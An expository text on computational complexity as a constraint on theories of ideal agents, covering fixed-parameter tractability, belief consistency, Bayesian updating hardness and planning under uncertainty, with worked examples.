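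Polynomial time is much too loose a limit for snap judgements. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron needs a few milliseconds for each step, while people carry out some complex tasks, such as recognising an object, in a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for fewer than 100 steps in sequence. An $n^2$ algorithm with an input of size 100 takes 10,000 steps, or 50 seconds at 5 milliseconds each. The brain can avoid some of this delay by having many neurons work at once, but only if the steps don't depend on one another's results. Theorists suspect that for some problems in P they do, so that no realistic number of processors would speed up the work dramatically.

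The psychologists Laura Martignon and Michael Schmitt wanted a stricter limit for thinking in general. They considered anything whose number of steps grows faster than quadratically "excessively complicated". Van Rooij replies that even quite simple strategies reach quadratic growth. For example, someone planning Saturday might drop the activity with the most clashes, then look for the next worst, and so on. Each round involves checking up to $n$ activities, and there can be up to $n$ rounds, so the strategy takes about $n^2$ steps. Even then, it doesn't guarantee the best plan.

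### Is it too strict?

Suppose there are 100 activities for Saturday and dropping ten of them would remove every clash. To find such a set of ten, we pick any clash. At least one of its two activities must be dropped, so we try dropping the first and, separately, the second. In each case we pick a remaining clash and do the same again. Every choice uses up one of the ten drops, so after ten rounds there are at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, cases. If each case takes about 100 steps, the whole search takes about 100,000 steps. Checking every subset of the 100 activities would mean checking roughly $10^{30}$ subsets.

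With $n$ activities and at most $k$ drops, this takes about $2^k n$ steps. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a feature $k$ of its input if some algorithm solves it in at most

$$f(k) \cdot n^c$$

steps, where $c$ is a constant and $f$ can grow as fast as it likes but doesn't depend on $n$. Computer scientists call $k$ the parameter. A running time of $n^k$ does not qualify. It is polynomial for any fixed $k$, but its exponent rises with $k$, and the difference is enormous. These figures from van Rooij are for 10,000 steps a second.

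| Activities, $n$ | Drops, $k$ | $2^k n$ steps | $n^k$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 seconds | 320 million years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 minutes | $3 \times 10^{18}$ years |
| 100 | 20 | 2.9 hours | $3 \times 10^{28}$ years |
| 1,000 | 20 | 29 hours | $3 \times 10^{48}$ years |

A rule due to Sam Buss helps explain why the length of the list matters so little. With ten drops allowed, any activity that clashes with more than ten others must be dropped, because keeping it would mean dropping all of them. Any activity that clashes with nothing can stay and be set aside. Once neither rule applies any more, ten drops can resolve the clashes among at most 110 activities: the ten dropped and up to ten that clash with each. If more than 110 are left, no plan with ten drops exists. The hard part of the problem therefore involves at most 110 activities, even if the list started with a million.

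Cleverer rules reduce the work further. Van Rooij cites a 2001 algorithm that takes about $1.28^k + kn$ steps, which is roughly 1,000 for 100 activities and ten drops if we ignore constant factors.

This gives a good reason to doubt that all exponential algorithms are impractical, which was the assumption behind using polynomial time as a filter. Van Rooij (2008) argues in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* that the P-Cognition thesis may exclude true theories of the mind. She replaces it with the FPT-Cognition thesis, first proposed in her dissertation, that minds compute only functions that are fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice.

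Without the words "small in practice", one could choose the input size itself as the parameter, and every problem in NP would pass. We can derive the function $f$ mathematically, but we can only learn by observation whether $k$ is small. If 30 separate pairs of activities clash on Saturday, the person has to drop at least 30 activities, and $2^{30} \times 100$ is about $10^{11}$ steps. *A Note On Tractability and AI*, which applies the idea to artificial intelligence, considers growth of order $2^{O(k)}$ workable on inputs where $k$ is guaranteed to be small, but few models of human choice come with such a guarantee.

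Intuition is also a poor guide to which parameter matters. In one influential theory, people understand an analogy, such as the one between an atom and the solar system, by finding the largest structure that the two have in common. This problem is NP-hard, and researchers had published several guesses about which restrictions would make it easy. Wareham, who helped test these guesses in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* (van Rooij, Evans and colleagues), reports in *How We Think* that all of them were wrong. Keeping the number of matched objects small does make the problem easy, and this result gives experimenters much more to work with than an NP-hardness proof alone. *Why is a raven like a writing desk?*, a thesis on the same theory, uses it to predict that people in a behavioural experiment should find good analogies quickly when few objects match and do worse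 as the number grows.

### When a small parameter doesn't help

Now suppose the person has 1,000 activities and wants to know whether they can keep ten without a clash. The parameter is the number kept. Branching on clashes no longer works, because dropping an activity fills none of the ten places, so the search can go on for hundreds of rounds.

This version of the problem is W[1]-hard, which means that a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in W[1], a class of problems with parameters. Theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, much as they believe that P and NP differ.

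W[1]-hardness proofs use reductions in which the new parameter may depend only on the old one, not on the input size. This is why the fast method for dropping ten activities can't be reused for keeping ten. Keeping ten out of 1,000 means dropping 990, and keeping ten out of 2,000 means dropping 1,990, so the number dropped depends on the input size.

How hard the department's problem is depends on the choice of parameter. As before, each applicant is worth 1 and each conflict costs 1. Van Rooij proves that the problem is W[1]-hard if the parameter is the total value the department wants. But it is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is $q$, the amount by which the chosen set's value must exceed the value of hiring everybody. A rejection is worth making only if it raises the value by at least 1, so the search never needs more than $q$ rejections and takes about $2^q n$ steps. In the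 ring of five applicants, hiring everybody is worth 0 and the best set is worth 2, so $q$ is 2.

If the applicants have different individual values, the problem becomes W[1]-hard for $q$ too. It is tractable again if both $q$ and the highest individual value are small. Anyone who defends a model by saying that "the numbers are small in real life" therefore has to specify which numbers are small and check that the problem is tractable when they are.

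### Small inputs, parallel hardware, randomness and quantum computers

Most people who defend an NP-hard model begin by saying that real inputs are small. Van Rooij accepts this where it is true, since intractability is not a problem for an agent with few options. The number of options an agent can handle depends on its speed. In ten seconds, an agent that takes 100 steps a second can check every subset of about ten options, and one that takes a billion steps a second can do so for 33. The defender then has to write the limit into the model, which means the model no longer applies to a person with 50 options.

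The brain's ability to do many things at once, another common reply, doesn't make a $2^n$ exhaustive search tractable. If $S$ processors share the work perfectly, they divide the running time by $S$. Even if each of the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons were a full processor and coordination took no time, exhaustive search could handle only 36 more options than a single processor could in the same time. To keep up with exponential growth, the number of processors would have to grow exponentially as well. For 300 options that means about $10^{90}$ processors, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Parallel hardware can still make a great difference to an $n^2$ algorithm with a tight deadline.

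The same holds for groups of people. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, treat societies as computers whose parts are people. A larger population has more processors but is harder to coordinate. They count the communication a computation needs as well as the time, and point out that an optimal allocation of resources is irrelevant if computing it takes exponential time or an astronomical number of messages.

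Appeals to randomness often confuse random behavior with nondeterminism. The N in NP stands for "nondeterministic" and refers to an imaginary machine that has several possible next steps and counts as solving a problem if even one of its possible runs leads to the answer. A mind that behaves randomly follows only one of those runs. If exactly one plan out of $2^{100}$ is best, a random guess finds it with a probability of about 1 in $10^{30}$. Algorithms that use random numbers in cleverer ways are often useful, but most theorists expect them to speed up computation by at most a polynomial factor, though this too is unproven.

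Quantum computers are a more serious challenge to the invariance thesis. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that splits large numbers into their prime factors in polynomial time, which no known algorithm for ordinary computers can do. But factoring is probably not NP-hard, and nobody has found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem that is. A quantum computer can represent all $2^n$ plans at once, but a measurement returns only one of them, so Van Rooij overstates the power of quantum computers by describing them as machines that can do arbitrarily many computations in parallel. Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm finds the right plan in about $2^{n/2}$ steps, and other researchers have proved that no quantum algorithm does better without using the problem's structure. For 100 activities at a billion steps a second, Grover's algorithm would take 13 days, while the best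 ordinary algorithm, which uses the structure, would take 0.08 seconds.

Brains are also probably not quantum computers in any useful sense. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that quantum states in neurons lose coherence within $10^{-13}$ seconds, about ten billion times faster than a neuron fires.

### Setting the limit for a particular agent

The best place to start is the agent's budget: how many steps it can take in a second, how many it can take at once, and how long it has before it must act. One also needs to know how large its inputs get and which features of them stay small. With these numbers in hand, the test is whether the best known algorithm fits into the budget on the inputs that the agent meets. It then makes no difference whether the formula for the running time is polynomial or exponential. (If the hard inputs are rare, the worst case may be the wrong thing to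 measure.)

Often nobody has these numbers, because the hardware is unknown or the theory is supposed to hold for inputs of any size. Polynomial time is then the sensible limit, except that running time may grow faster in parameters that independent evidence shows to be small. If the problem is NP-hard, and also W[1]-hard for all these parameters combined, the model appears to fail, though nobody has proved that P and NP differ. A model that passes the test is still only a candidate, and a model of snap judgements must also stay within the limit of about 100 sequential steps.

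Suppose a person thinks at 100 steps a second and has ten seconds, or 1,000 steps, to plan a Saturday with 100 possible activities. Simple branching takes eight seconds if three activities have to be dropped, but 17 minutes if ten do. The 2001 algorithm handles ten in about ten seconds, again ignoring constant factors, so a critic can't yet rule the model out. If 60 have to be dropped, even that algorithm takes more than seven hours.

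## Work out the cost of consistent beliefs and Bayesian updating

In the models so far, the agent already had its beliefs and only needed to choose. An ideal agent also has to keep its beliefs free of contradiction and revise them correctly when it learns something new. Either task can be intractable even if the choice that follows is trivial.

### Beliefs that can't all be true

Someone planning a dinner believes four things: Ann or Ben will come, if Ann comes then Carl will come, if Ben comes then Carl will come, and Carl won't come. Any three of these beliefs can be true together, but all four can't. Checking the beliefs two or three at a time would miss the contradiction.

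A set of beliefs is consistent if some way of assigning "true" or "false" to the basic propositions (here, that Ann, Ben and Carl will come) makes every belief true. Finding out whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and 3-SAT is a special case of it. We can read any SAT problem as a list of somebody's beliefs, so a fast consistency check would be a fast method for SAT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* treats consistency checking and SAT as the same problem. Stephen Cook's proof that SAT is NP-hard was the first NP-hardness result.

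The obvious way to check for consistency is a truth table, which has one line for each assignment of truth values. Three propositions need 8 lines, and $n$ propositions need $2^n$. In *Computational Complexity and the Universal Acceptance of Logic* (1984), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even after running for 20 billion years, an estimate of the age of the universe at the time, it would not finish the table for 138 independent propositions. If a proton is $10^{-15}$ metres across, the computer would check about $1.9 \times 10^{41}$ lines in that time, which is just enough for 137 propositions, but 138 need $3.5 \times 10^{41}$.

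Most people have far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, complained of theories that assume people have "God's brain". His calculation illustrates the problem, but it only applies to checking beliefs with truth tables. The dinner planner can start from "Carl won't come", infer that neither Ann nor Ben will come, and see at once that this contradicts the first belief. There are also faster methods for harder cases. In 2011 Timon Hertli proved that a randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ propositions in about $1.308^n$ steps. For 138 propositions, that would take less than five months at a billion steps a second, or about 40 billionths of a second on Cherniak's computer.

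Only the NP-hardness of SAT limits every method, again assuming that P and NP differ. But it doesn't imply that any particular number of propositions, such as 138, is too many. Modern satisfiability solvers handle many far larger sets.

### Proving a contradiction, and knowing what follows

An agent whose beliefs are consistent can save work by remembering one truth assignment that makes them all true. If a new belief is also true under that assignment, the enlarged set is consistent. If not, the agent has to search for another assignment, which may take a long time.

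Showing that beliefs contradict one another seems harder, because there may be no short proof. The four dinner beliefs are contradictory exactly if the statement "at least one of these beliefs is false" is a tautology, meaning it is true under every assignment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some tautologies with fewer than 100 basic propositions probably have only astronomically long proofs in an ordinary system of logic. An agent with contradictory beliefs might therefore be unable to write down a proof of the contradiction, even if someone told it that one existed.

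This is awkward for the standard logics of knowledge, which imply that an agent knows every tautology and everything that follows from what it knows. Anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would then also know that there are infinitely many primes. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. It gets worse in richer logics. If the agent reasons about what other people know, checking consistency is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. In first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", no algorithm can check consistency in every case.

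Some philosophers reply that these logics describe what an agent could know in principle. In 2014, Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets instead proposed logics that record the evidence for each piece of knowledge. If an agent knows a statement on the basis of certain evidence, an algorithm can find a proof of the statement in time polynomial in the length of the evidence and the statement. Cherniak responded with a theory of minimal rationality, which requires agents to make only some valid inferences.

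The problem remains when probabilities replace true and false. Probability theory requires every tautology to have a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. An agent could obey this rule with little computation by being certain of one complete assignment of truth values and checking every statement against it, but then no evidence could change its mind. If the agent instead gives every statement that could be true a probability above 0, only contradictions have a probability of 0. An agent that can compute these probabilities can therefore solve SAT by checking whether a formula's probability is above 0.

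### Storing probabilities without listing them all

A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every possible state of the world and revises them by Bayes' rule when it gets evidence. But $n$ yes-or-no variables have $2^n$ combinations, so an agent that had to store a probability for each one would soon run out of memory as $n$ grew.

A Bayesian network avoids the list by recording which variables depend directly on which. Suppose a colleague may be late because of a train strike or snow. A strike has a probability of 0.1 and snow, independently, a probability of 0.2. The colleague is late with a probability of 0.1 if there is neither, 0.5 if there is only snow, 0.8 if there is only a strike and 0.9 if there are both. In the network, an arrow runs from each cause to the lateness, and the causes are its "parents". The probability of any combination is the product of one entry for each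 variable:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Here the network needs six numbers, only one fewer than the full list, which needs seven because the eighth follows from the others. The difference grows quickly with more variables. If none of 30 variables has more than three parents, the network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers instead of about a billion.

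Now the colleague is late, and the agent wants to know how likely it is that there is a strike. It adds up the combinations in which the colleague is late:

| Strike | Snow | Probability of this combination and lateness |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.090 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018 |

The total is 0.244, and strikes account for 0.082 of it, so the probability of a strike has risen from 0.1 to 0.082/0.244, or about 0.34. But each further variable that the agent hasn't observed doubles the number of rows, so updating this way expands the list that the network had compressed.

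### Why reading off one probability is hard

As we saw with the department's applicants, a large number of rows doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Liu credits Gregory Cooper with showing in 1990 that exact inference in compact Bayesian networks can encode NP-hard problems. A reduction from 3-SAT explains why. We turn every proposition into a variable that is true with probability 1/2. We turn each condition into a variable whose parents are the propositions it mentions, and which is true exactly when they satisfy it. A chain of further variables records whether all the conditions up to that point are true. The last variable in the chain then has the probability

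$$P(\text{all conditions true}) = \frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^n}$$

This probability is 0 for the four dinner beliefs. Without "Carl won't come" it is 3/8, because three of the eight assignments make the other beliefs true. An agent that can read off this probability knows whether the beliefs are consistent and how many assignments satisfy them. Counting those assignments seems to be much harder than finding out whether any exist. In 1996, Dan Roth extended this connection with counting to a broad class of logical and probabilistic reasoning.

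In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that even approximating the answer can be NP-hard. If the estimate only has to be within some percentage of the true probability, the reduction above still works, because an estimate of 0 meets that standard only when the true probability is 0.

Suppose instead that the estimate may be off by as much as some fixed amount, such as 0.4. We ask for the probability that the first proposition is true, given that all the conditions are true. If every satisfying assignment makes the proposition true, the probability is 1, so the estimate is at least 0.6. If every one makes it false, the probability is 0, so the estimate is at most 0.4. We therefore set the proposition to true if the estimate is above 0.5 and to false otherwise. If some satisfying assignments make it true and others make it false, either choice is safe. We add our choice to the evidence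 and repeat for the next proposition. After $n$ rounds we have a complete assignment, which satisfies the conditions if any assignment does, and we check whether it does. We could therefore solve 3-SAT even with estimates this crude.

Simulation doesn't help in these cases. We can easily draw random samples from a network by starting with the variables that have no parents and following the arrows. In a thousand simulated mornings, the colleague is late on about 244, and the fraction of those with a strike is a decent estimate of the probability of a strike given that the colleague is late. But if only one assignment in $2^{100}$ fits the evidence, we would need about $10^{30}$ samples to expect one we could use.

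### Networks that make updating easy

The simplest easy network is a chain, in which each variable depends only on the one before. To find the probability of the last variable, the agent doesn't need to add up every path through the chain. It works forwards:

$$P(x_{i+1}) = \sum_{x_i} P(x_i)\, P(x_{i+1} \mid x_i)$$

Each step takes four multiplications and two additions, so 100 variables take fewer than 600 operations. This is the same kind of shortcut as the one for the walker's fastest route.

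The method also works on trees and, more generally, on networks with at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The train example has this shape. In the reduction from 3-SAT, one proposition usually appears in several conditions, whose results come together again further down. This creates loops, so the agent can no longer handle the branches separately.

A few loops in the network add little computation. The agent can remove the unobserved variables one at a time, keeping a table for the variables linked to the one it removes. A network's treewidth, $w$, is roughly the number of variables that such a table has to cover if the agent removes them in the best order. With $n$ yes-or-no variables, updating takes about $n \cdot 2^{w}$ steps, so it is fixed-parameter tractable for treewidth. For 1,000 variables, that is about 32,000 steps with a treewidth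 of 5 and about $10^{18}$ with a treewidth of 50. Someone who claims that people are Bayesians could use this to defend the claim, but would need evidence that the dependencies among people's beliefs have a small treewidth.

### Knowing how a signal arises

Liu shows that updating can be intractable even with only two states of the world and two actions. Many economic models are this small, so the result matters even if, as an economist might say, few need hundreds of variables. The work is a single-author preprint dated 31 August 2026, so few people can have checked it yet, but for two states the main constructions are short enough to follow by hand.

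Suppose, for example, that a regulator has to approve or reject a drug that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 1/2. Before deciding, the regulator sees the result of a trial and knows exactly how the trial works. Liu's model represents this knowledge as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not". Its inputs are the true state (safe or dangerous) and a string of random bits, and its output is the signal the regulator sees.

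The states, their prior probabilities, the actions and the utilities stay fixed. Only the circuit and the signal vary, so the input size is the length of their descriptions. A tractable decision method has to work for every circuit and return an action in time polynomial in this length.

With a table of how likely each signal is in each state, applying Bayes' rule would take only a few multiplications. Economic theory usually takes such a table for granted. A regulator who has only the circuit can easily run it forwards, by supplying a state and some random bits, but working backwards from a signal is another matter. If the circuit uses $r$ random bits, the probability of signal $s$ in state $\theta$ is

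$$q(s \mid \theta) = \frac{\text{number of random strings that produce } s \text{ in state } \theta}{2^r}$$

With 100 random bits, a complete count has to cover about $10^{30}$ strings.

### Choosing the best action exactly

Liu's first theorem is that exact Bayes-optimal choice is tractable if and only if one action is best in every state. If approving the drug were best whether or not it was safe, the regulator could ignore the trial. When no single action is best in every state, no polynomial-time method finds the best action for all circuits and signals.

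The proof uses Majority-SAT, the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. The theorem holds if P differs from PP, the class of problems that reduce to Majority-SAT in polynomial time. PP contains NP, so this assumption is safer than assuming that P differs from NP.

To see how it works for the regulator, take any formula and build a trial around it. The trial draws a random assignment and checks whether it makes the formula true. If it doesn't, the drug passes with probability 3/8 if it is safe and 5/8 if it is dangerous. If it does, the two probabilities swap places. Let $z$ be the share of assignments that make the formula true. Since both states are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

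$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \tfrac{3}{8}(1-z) + \tfrac{5}{8}z = \tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{z}{4}$$

This is above one half exactly when $z$ is. The regulator should approve the drug after a pass if most assignments make the formula true, and reject it if most make it false. If exactly half do, both decisions are equally good, so we can't learn from the regulator's choice that there was a tie. Liu therefore adds two random bits that move an exact tie slightly to the "no" side. A method that always finds the best decision would then solve Majority-SAT. The same idea works for other decisions, because whenever no action is best in every state, some pair of nearby beliefs has different best actions.

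The problem is hard even though there are only two possible signals, pass and fail. But with a formula of 100 propositions, the probability that the drug is safe can be within $10^{-31}$ of one half, in which case the wrong decision lowers the regulator's expected utility by less than $10^{-31}$. An economist could accept this theorem and claim only that people get very close to the optimum.

### Doing reasonably well after every signal

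Liu's second theorem deals with this reply. Suppose the method only has to achieve a share $c$ of the best possible expected utility, but has to do so after every signal that can occur. A regulator who ignores the trial and always approves gets at least half of the best possible utility, because even a wrong decision is worth 1/2. In general, if $u(a,\theta)$ is the utility of action $a$ in state $\theta$, and $M_\theta$ is the highest utility available in that state, the best guarantee from a fixed action is

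$$\gamma_{\text{sig}} = \max_{a} \min_{\theta} \frac{u(a,\theta)}{M_\theta}$$

If P and NP differ, no deterministic polynomial-time method guarantees more than this. For the regulator, 50% takes no effort and 51% is intractable.

The proof turns the regulator's decisions into a search for a satisfying assignment. Given two formulas, A and B, we build a trial that draws a random assignment. If the drug is safe, an alarm sounds when the assignment satisfies A. If the drug is dangerous, the alarm sounds when the assignment satisfies B. If the method approves the drug after an alarm, B can't be the only satisfiable formula. If it were, the alarm would prove that the drug was dangerous, and approving it would achieve only 50%. So we can discard B without losing the last satisfiable formula. If the method rejects the drug, we can discard A for the same reason.

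To solve SAT for a formula with $n$ propositions, we make two copies of the formula, set the first proposition to true in one and false in the other, and use the method to choose which copy to discard. We repeat this on the remaining copy for each of the other propositions. After $n$ choices, one assignment is left, and we check whether it satisfies the formula.

The percentages mean little, since they depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding 9 to every utility leaves the regulator's preferences unchanged, but a fixed action now guarantees 95%. The important result is that no tractable method can guarantee more than a regulator could without reading the results. Flipping a coin between approval and rejection raises the guarantee from 50% to 75% on the original scale, because in either state the regulator is right half the time. Guaranteeing more than 75% is again intractable, provided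 that NP contains problems that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves with one-sided error (RP ≠ NP).

This time the stakes are high, but the signal may almost never occur. If only one assignment in $2^{100}$ satisfies the formula, the alarm sounds with probability less than $10^{-30}$, so the regulator's expected loss from mishandling it is negligible.

### Doing reasonably well on average

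It seems fairer to judge the method by its average result over all signals. A regulator who ignores the trial gets 3/4 on average, and one who always knows the truth gets 1. Writing $V^{\text{NI}}$ for the best average without information and $V^{\text{FI}}$ for the average with full information, Liu's third theorem puts the threshold at

$$\gamma_{\text{EA}} = \frac{V^{\text{NI}}}{V^{\text{FI}}}$$

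which is 75% for the regulator. No deterministic polynomial-time method guarantees a larger share of the best achievable average for every circuit. A fourth theorem extends this to methods that use random numbers and only have to reach their target with a fixed probability, such as 99%.

Public-key encryption helps show why. Suppose the trial's report is an encrypted message that says "safe" or "dangerous". The regulator knows the public key and every step of the encryption, and the encrypted message determines the answer. But without the private key, the regulator can do little better than guess. The loss is now substantial and occurs with ordinary signals.

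Liu's proof starts from Statistical Difference, the problem of deciding whether the random outputs of two circuits are distributed almost identically or hardly overlap. We build a trial that takes its signal from one circuit if the drug is safe and from the other if it is dangerous. If the outputs hardly overlap, the signal almost reveals the state, and a method that guarantees 80% must average close to 0.8. If they are almost identical, no method can average much more than 0.75. We can therefore tell the two cases apart by running the method on simulated trials and checking its average. With an overlap or a difference of at most 1%, Liu's formula gives about 32,000 simulated signals per state.

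Both theorems assume that BPP differs from SZK. BPP contains the problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-third chance of error. SZK contains the problems for which someone with unlimited computing power can convince a checker that the answer is "yes" without revealing anything else, and Statistical Difference is among the hardest of them. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, so the conclusions of these theorems are less certain than those of the other two. Still, several cryptographic systems rely on problems in SZK being hard, and computer scientists widely believe that the two classes differ.

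### When only a few signals are possible

The circuits in Liu's proofs about averages can produce exponentially many signals. If the number of possible signals is small, a simple method works. The regulator simulates the trial $N$ times for each state and uses the frequency of each signal in place of the missing table. If the real trial produces a signal that never appeared in the simulations, the regulator takes a fixed action.

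Liu proves that for a target share $c$ below 1 and a failure probability $\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$N \ge \frac{2U^2 C}{(1-c)^2 (V^{\text{NI}})^2}\left(K \ln m + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

signals per state. Here $K$ is the number of possible signals, $m$ the number of actions, $U$ the highest utility and $C$ the sum of the squared prior probabilities. With ten possible signals, a regulator who wants 95% of the best average with 99% confidence needs about 8,700 simulations per state. With 1,000 signals it takes about 500,000. With $2^{100}$ signals the number is hopeless. For methods that learn about the circuit only from a fixed set of simulations, Liu also shows that, in the worst case, nothing can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

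This is consistent with the hardness result for two signals. The simulations will miss an alarm that sounds once in $10^{30}$ trials, but such an alarm hardly affects the average. The method also doesn't give certainty, because the simulated signals could happen to be unrepresentative. Liu conjectures that a deterministic method can guarantee a good average when few signals are possible, but this is an open question.

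| What the method has to achieve | What the regulator can guarantee without the trial | More is intractable if | With only two possible signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best action after every signal | Nothing, as no action is always best | P ≠ PP | Still intractable |
| A fixed share after every signal | 50% | P ≠ NP | Still intractable |
| The same, using random choices | 75% | RP ≠ NP | Still intractable |
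| A fixed share on average | 75% | BPP ≠ SZK | Open |
| The same, with high probability | 75% | BPP ≠ SZK | Tractable for any share below 100% |

To defend a model with Bayesian agents, an economist needs an assumption about the signals, even if the model has only two states and two actions. For example, the economist could assume that the signals' probabilities are easy to calculate, that there are few signals and a good average is enough, or that the process behind them has a simple structure. Such an assumption is probably reasonable for an ordinary drug trial, since trials aren't designed around arbitrary logical formulas.

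It is less reasonable when the sender of a signal benefits from confusion, such as a company that has to publish its accounts but would rather investors didn't understand them. Liu raises this possibility but doesn't prove that a sender can make a signal harder to interpret without changing the information it contains.

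## Work out the cost of planning and of playing against others

So far the agent has had one decision to make, even if that decision had many parts. But most decisions affect later ones. An agent may also have to act without knowing exactly what state the world is in, or alongside others who are making decisions too. Each of these complications changes how hard it is to find the best plan, sometimes drastically.

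### Planning when every state is visible

A technician looks after a machine that is either sound or worn. Each day she can run it or repair it. Running a sound machine earns 10, but there is a 50% chance that it will be worn the next morning. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. Repairing the machine earns nothing that day, but it will be sound the next morning.

This is a small Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and a table that gives the reward and the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so it doesn't matter how the machine became worn. The technician needs a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. An ideal agent has the policy with the highest expected total reward.

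She can find it by working backwards from the last day. If $V_t(s)$ is the highest expected total in state $s$ with $t$ days left, $R$ is the reward and $V_0$ is 0, then

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + V_{t-1}(s')\bigr]$$

On the last day she should run the machine in either state. With two days left, running a worn machine twice earns 8, but repairing it and then running it earns 10. In this example she should repair a worn machine on every day except the last. The method is also quick for larger processes. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 days, it takes about a billion multiplications, although there are $10^{100{,}000}$ policies.

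Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that solving a Markov decision process is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P. It is tractable, but most likely no highly parallel algorithm can solve it. But if every action has a certain outcome, parallel hardware can solve it very fast. Whether outcomes are uncertain therefore matters for a model of snap judgements, which have to fit into about 100 sequential steps.

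### Planning from a short description

If the machine has 30 parts, each either sound or worn, it has more than a billion states, too many to list in a table. People would instead describe it by its parts and what each action does to them.

Classical planning uses descriptions of this kind and leaves out uncertainty. In STRIPS, a planning language that Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971, a problem consists of conditions that can be true or false, a starting state, goals and a list of operators. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and effects, which hold afterwards. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives an example with three toy blocks. Block C is on A, B stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The operator that moves C to the table requires that C is on A and nothing is on C.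 Describing 20 blocks in this way takes 420 conditions and 7,600 operators, but the blocks can be arranged in vastly more ways.

Bylander proved that even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The class of all such problems, PSPACE, includes all of NP.

Planning is hard partly because a plan can be far longer than the description of the problem. For example, a planning problem can describe a counter with 30 binary digits. Each digit has an operator that changes it from 0 to 1 and resets all the digits to its right to 0, but the operator can be used only when those digits are all 1. The description fits on a few pages, but getting from all zeros to all ones takes $2^{30} - 1$ steps, which is more than a billion. With 300 digits, the plan would be too long for anyone to write down.

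An algorithm can still decide whether a plan exists without storing the plan. To check whether the agent can get from state X to state Y in 1,000 steps, it tries every possible halfway state Z and checks whether the agent can get from X to Z in 500 steps and from Z to Y in another 500. It checks each half in the same way, one after the other, reusing the same memory. For the 30-digit counter, it stores only about 30 halfway states at a time, but it may have to make $2^{930}$ checks. A search that marks every state it has visited would finish after roughly a billion states, but it would need enough memory to store all of them.

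Restricting the operators doesn't necessarily make planning tractable. Bylander showed that the problem remains PSPACE-complete with only two preconditions and two effects per operator, and researchers later proved the same for two preconditions and one effect. With one of each, the problem is NP-hard, but its exact complexity is still open, according to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*. They investigated whether such simple operators can force an agent into exponentially long plans. For six conditions, a two-week computation showed that the shortest plan never needs more than 39 steps, whereas visiting every state would take 63. This hints that the plans stay fairly short, but six conditions are very few.

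Like other critics of ideal agents, Bylander held that an intractable theory can't explain intelligence, but he allowed for theories in which the agent accepts partial or approximate solutions. With the blocks, for example, an agent can always put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most 40 moves for 20 blocks. Finding the plan with the fewest moves, however, is NP-hard. Bylander's objection therefore applies to a theory that people always build towers in the fewest possible moves, but not to a theory that they simply manage to build them.

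Planning from a short description of a problem gets harder when outcomes are uncertain. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that, for some very compact descriptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the optimal policy. The proof doesn't assume that P and NP are different.

### Planning without seeing the state

If the machine in the short-table example has a closed cover, the technician can no longer see whether it is worn. She sees only whether the day's output is good or flawed, and even a sound machine sometimes produces flawed output. Her problem is now a partially observable Markov decision process, so her policy has to specify an action for every sequence of observations she might have made.

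With two observations, there is one possible history before the first action, two before the second, four before the third, and so on. Over $T$ steps that makes $2^T - 1$ histories. With two actions to choose from after each, the number of policies is

$$2^{\,2^T - 1}$$

For five steps this is $2^{31}$, or about two billion. For ten steps it is $2^{1023}$, or about $10^{308}$.

The technician can find the best ten-step policy without comparing all $2^{1023}$ of them. The best action after "flawed, good" doesn't depend on what she would have done after "good, good", so she can work out each case separately. She tries an action, considers one possible observation, updates her probability that the machine is worn, and continues from there. Once she has the value of that branch, she can forget the details and reuse the memory for the next. Over ten steps, she looks at about 350,000 situations.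 That number still quadruples with every step, and at 50 steps it is about $4 \times 10^{29}$.

Because polynomial memory is enough, the problem is in PSPACE as long as the number of steps is fixed and not too large. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that it is PSPACE-complete. Oddly, the problem is easier for an agent that observes nothing. Its policy is just a list of actions, such as "run, run, repair", and someone can quickly check how good the list is. This version is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard.

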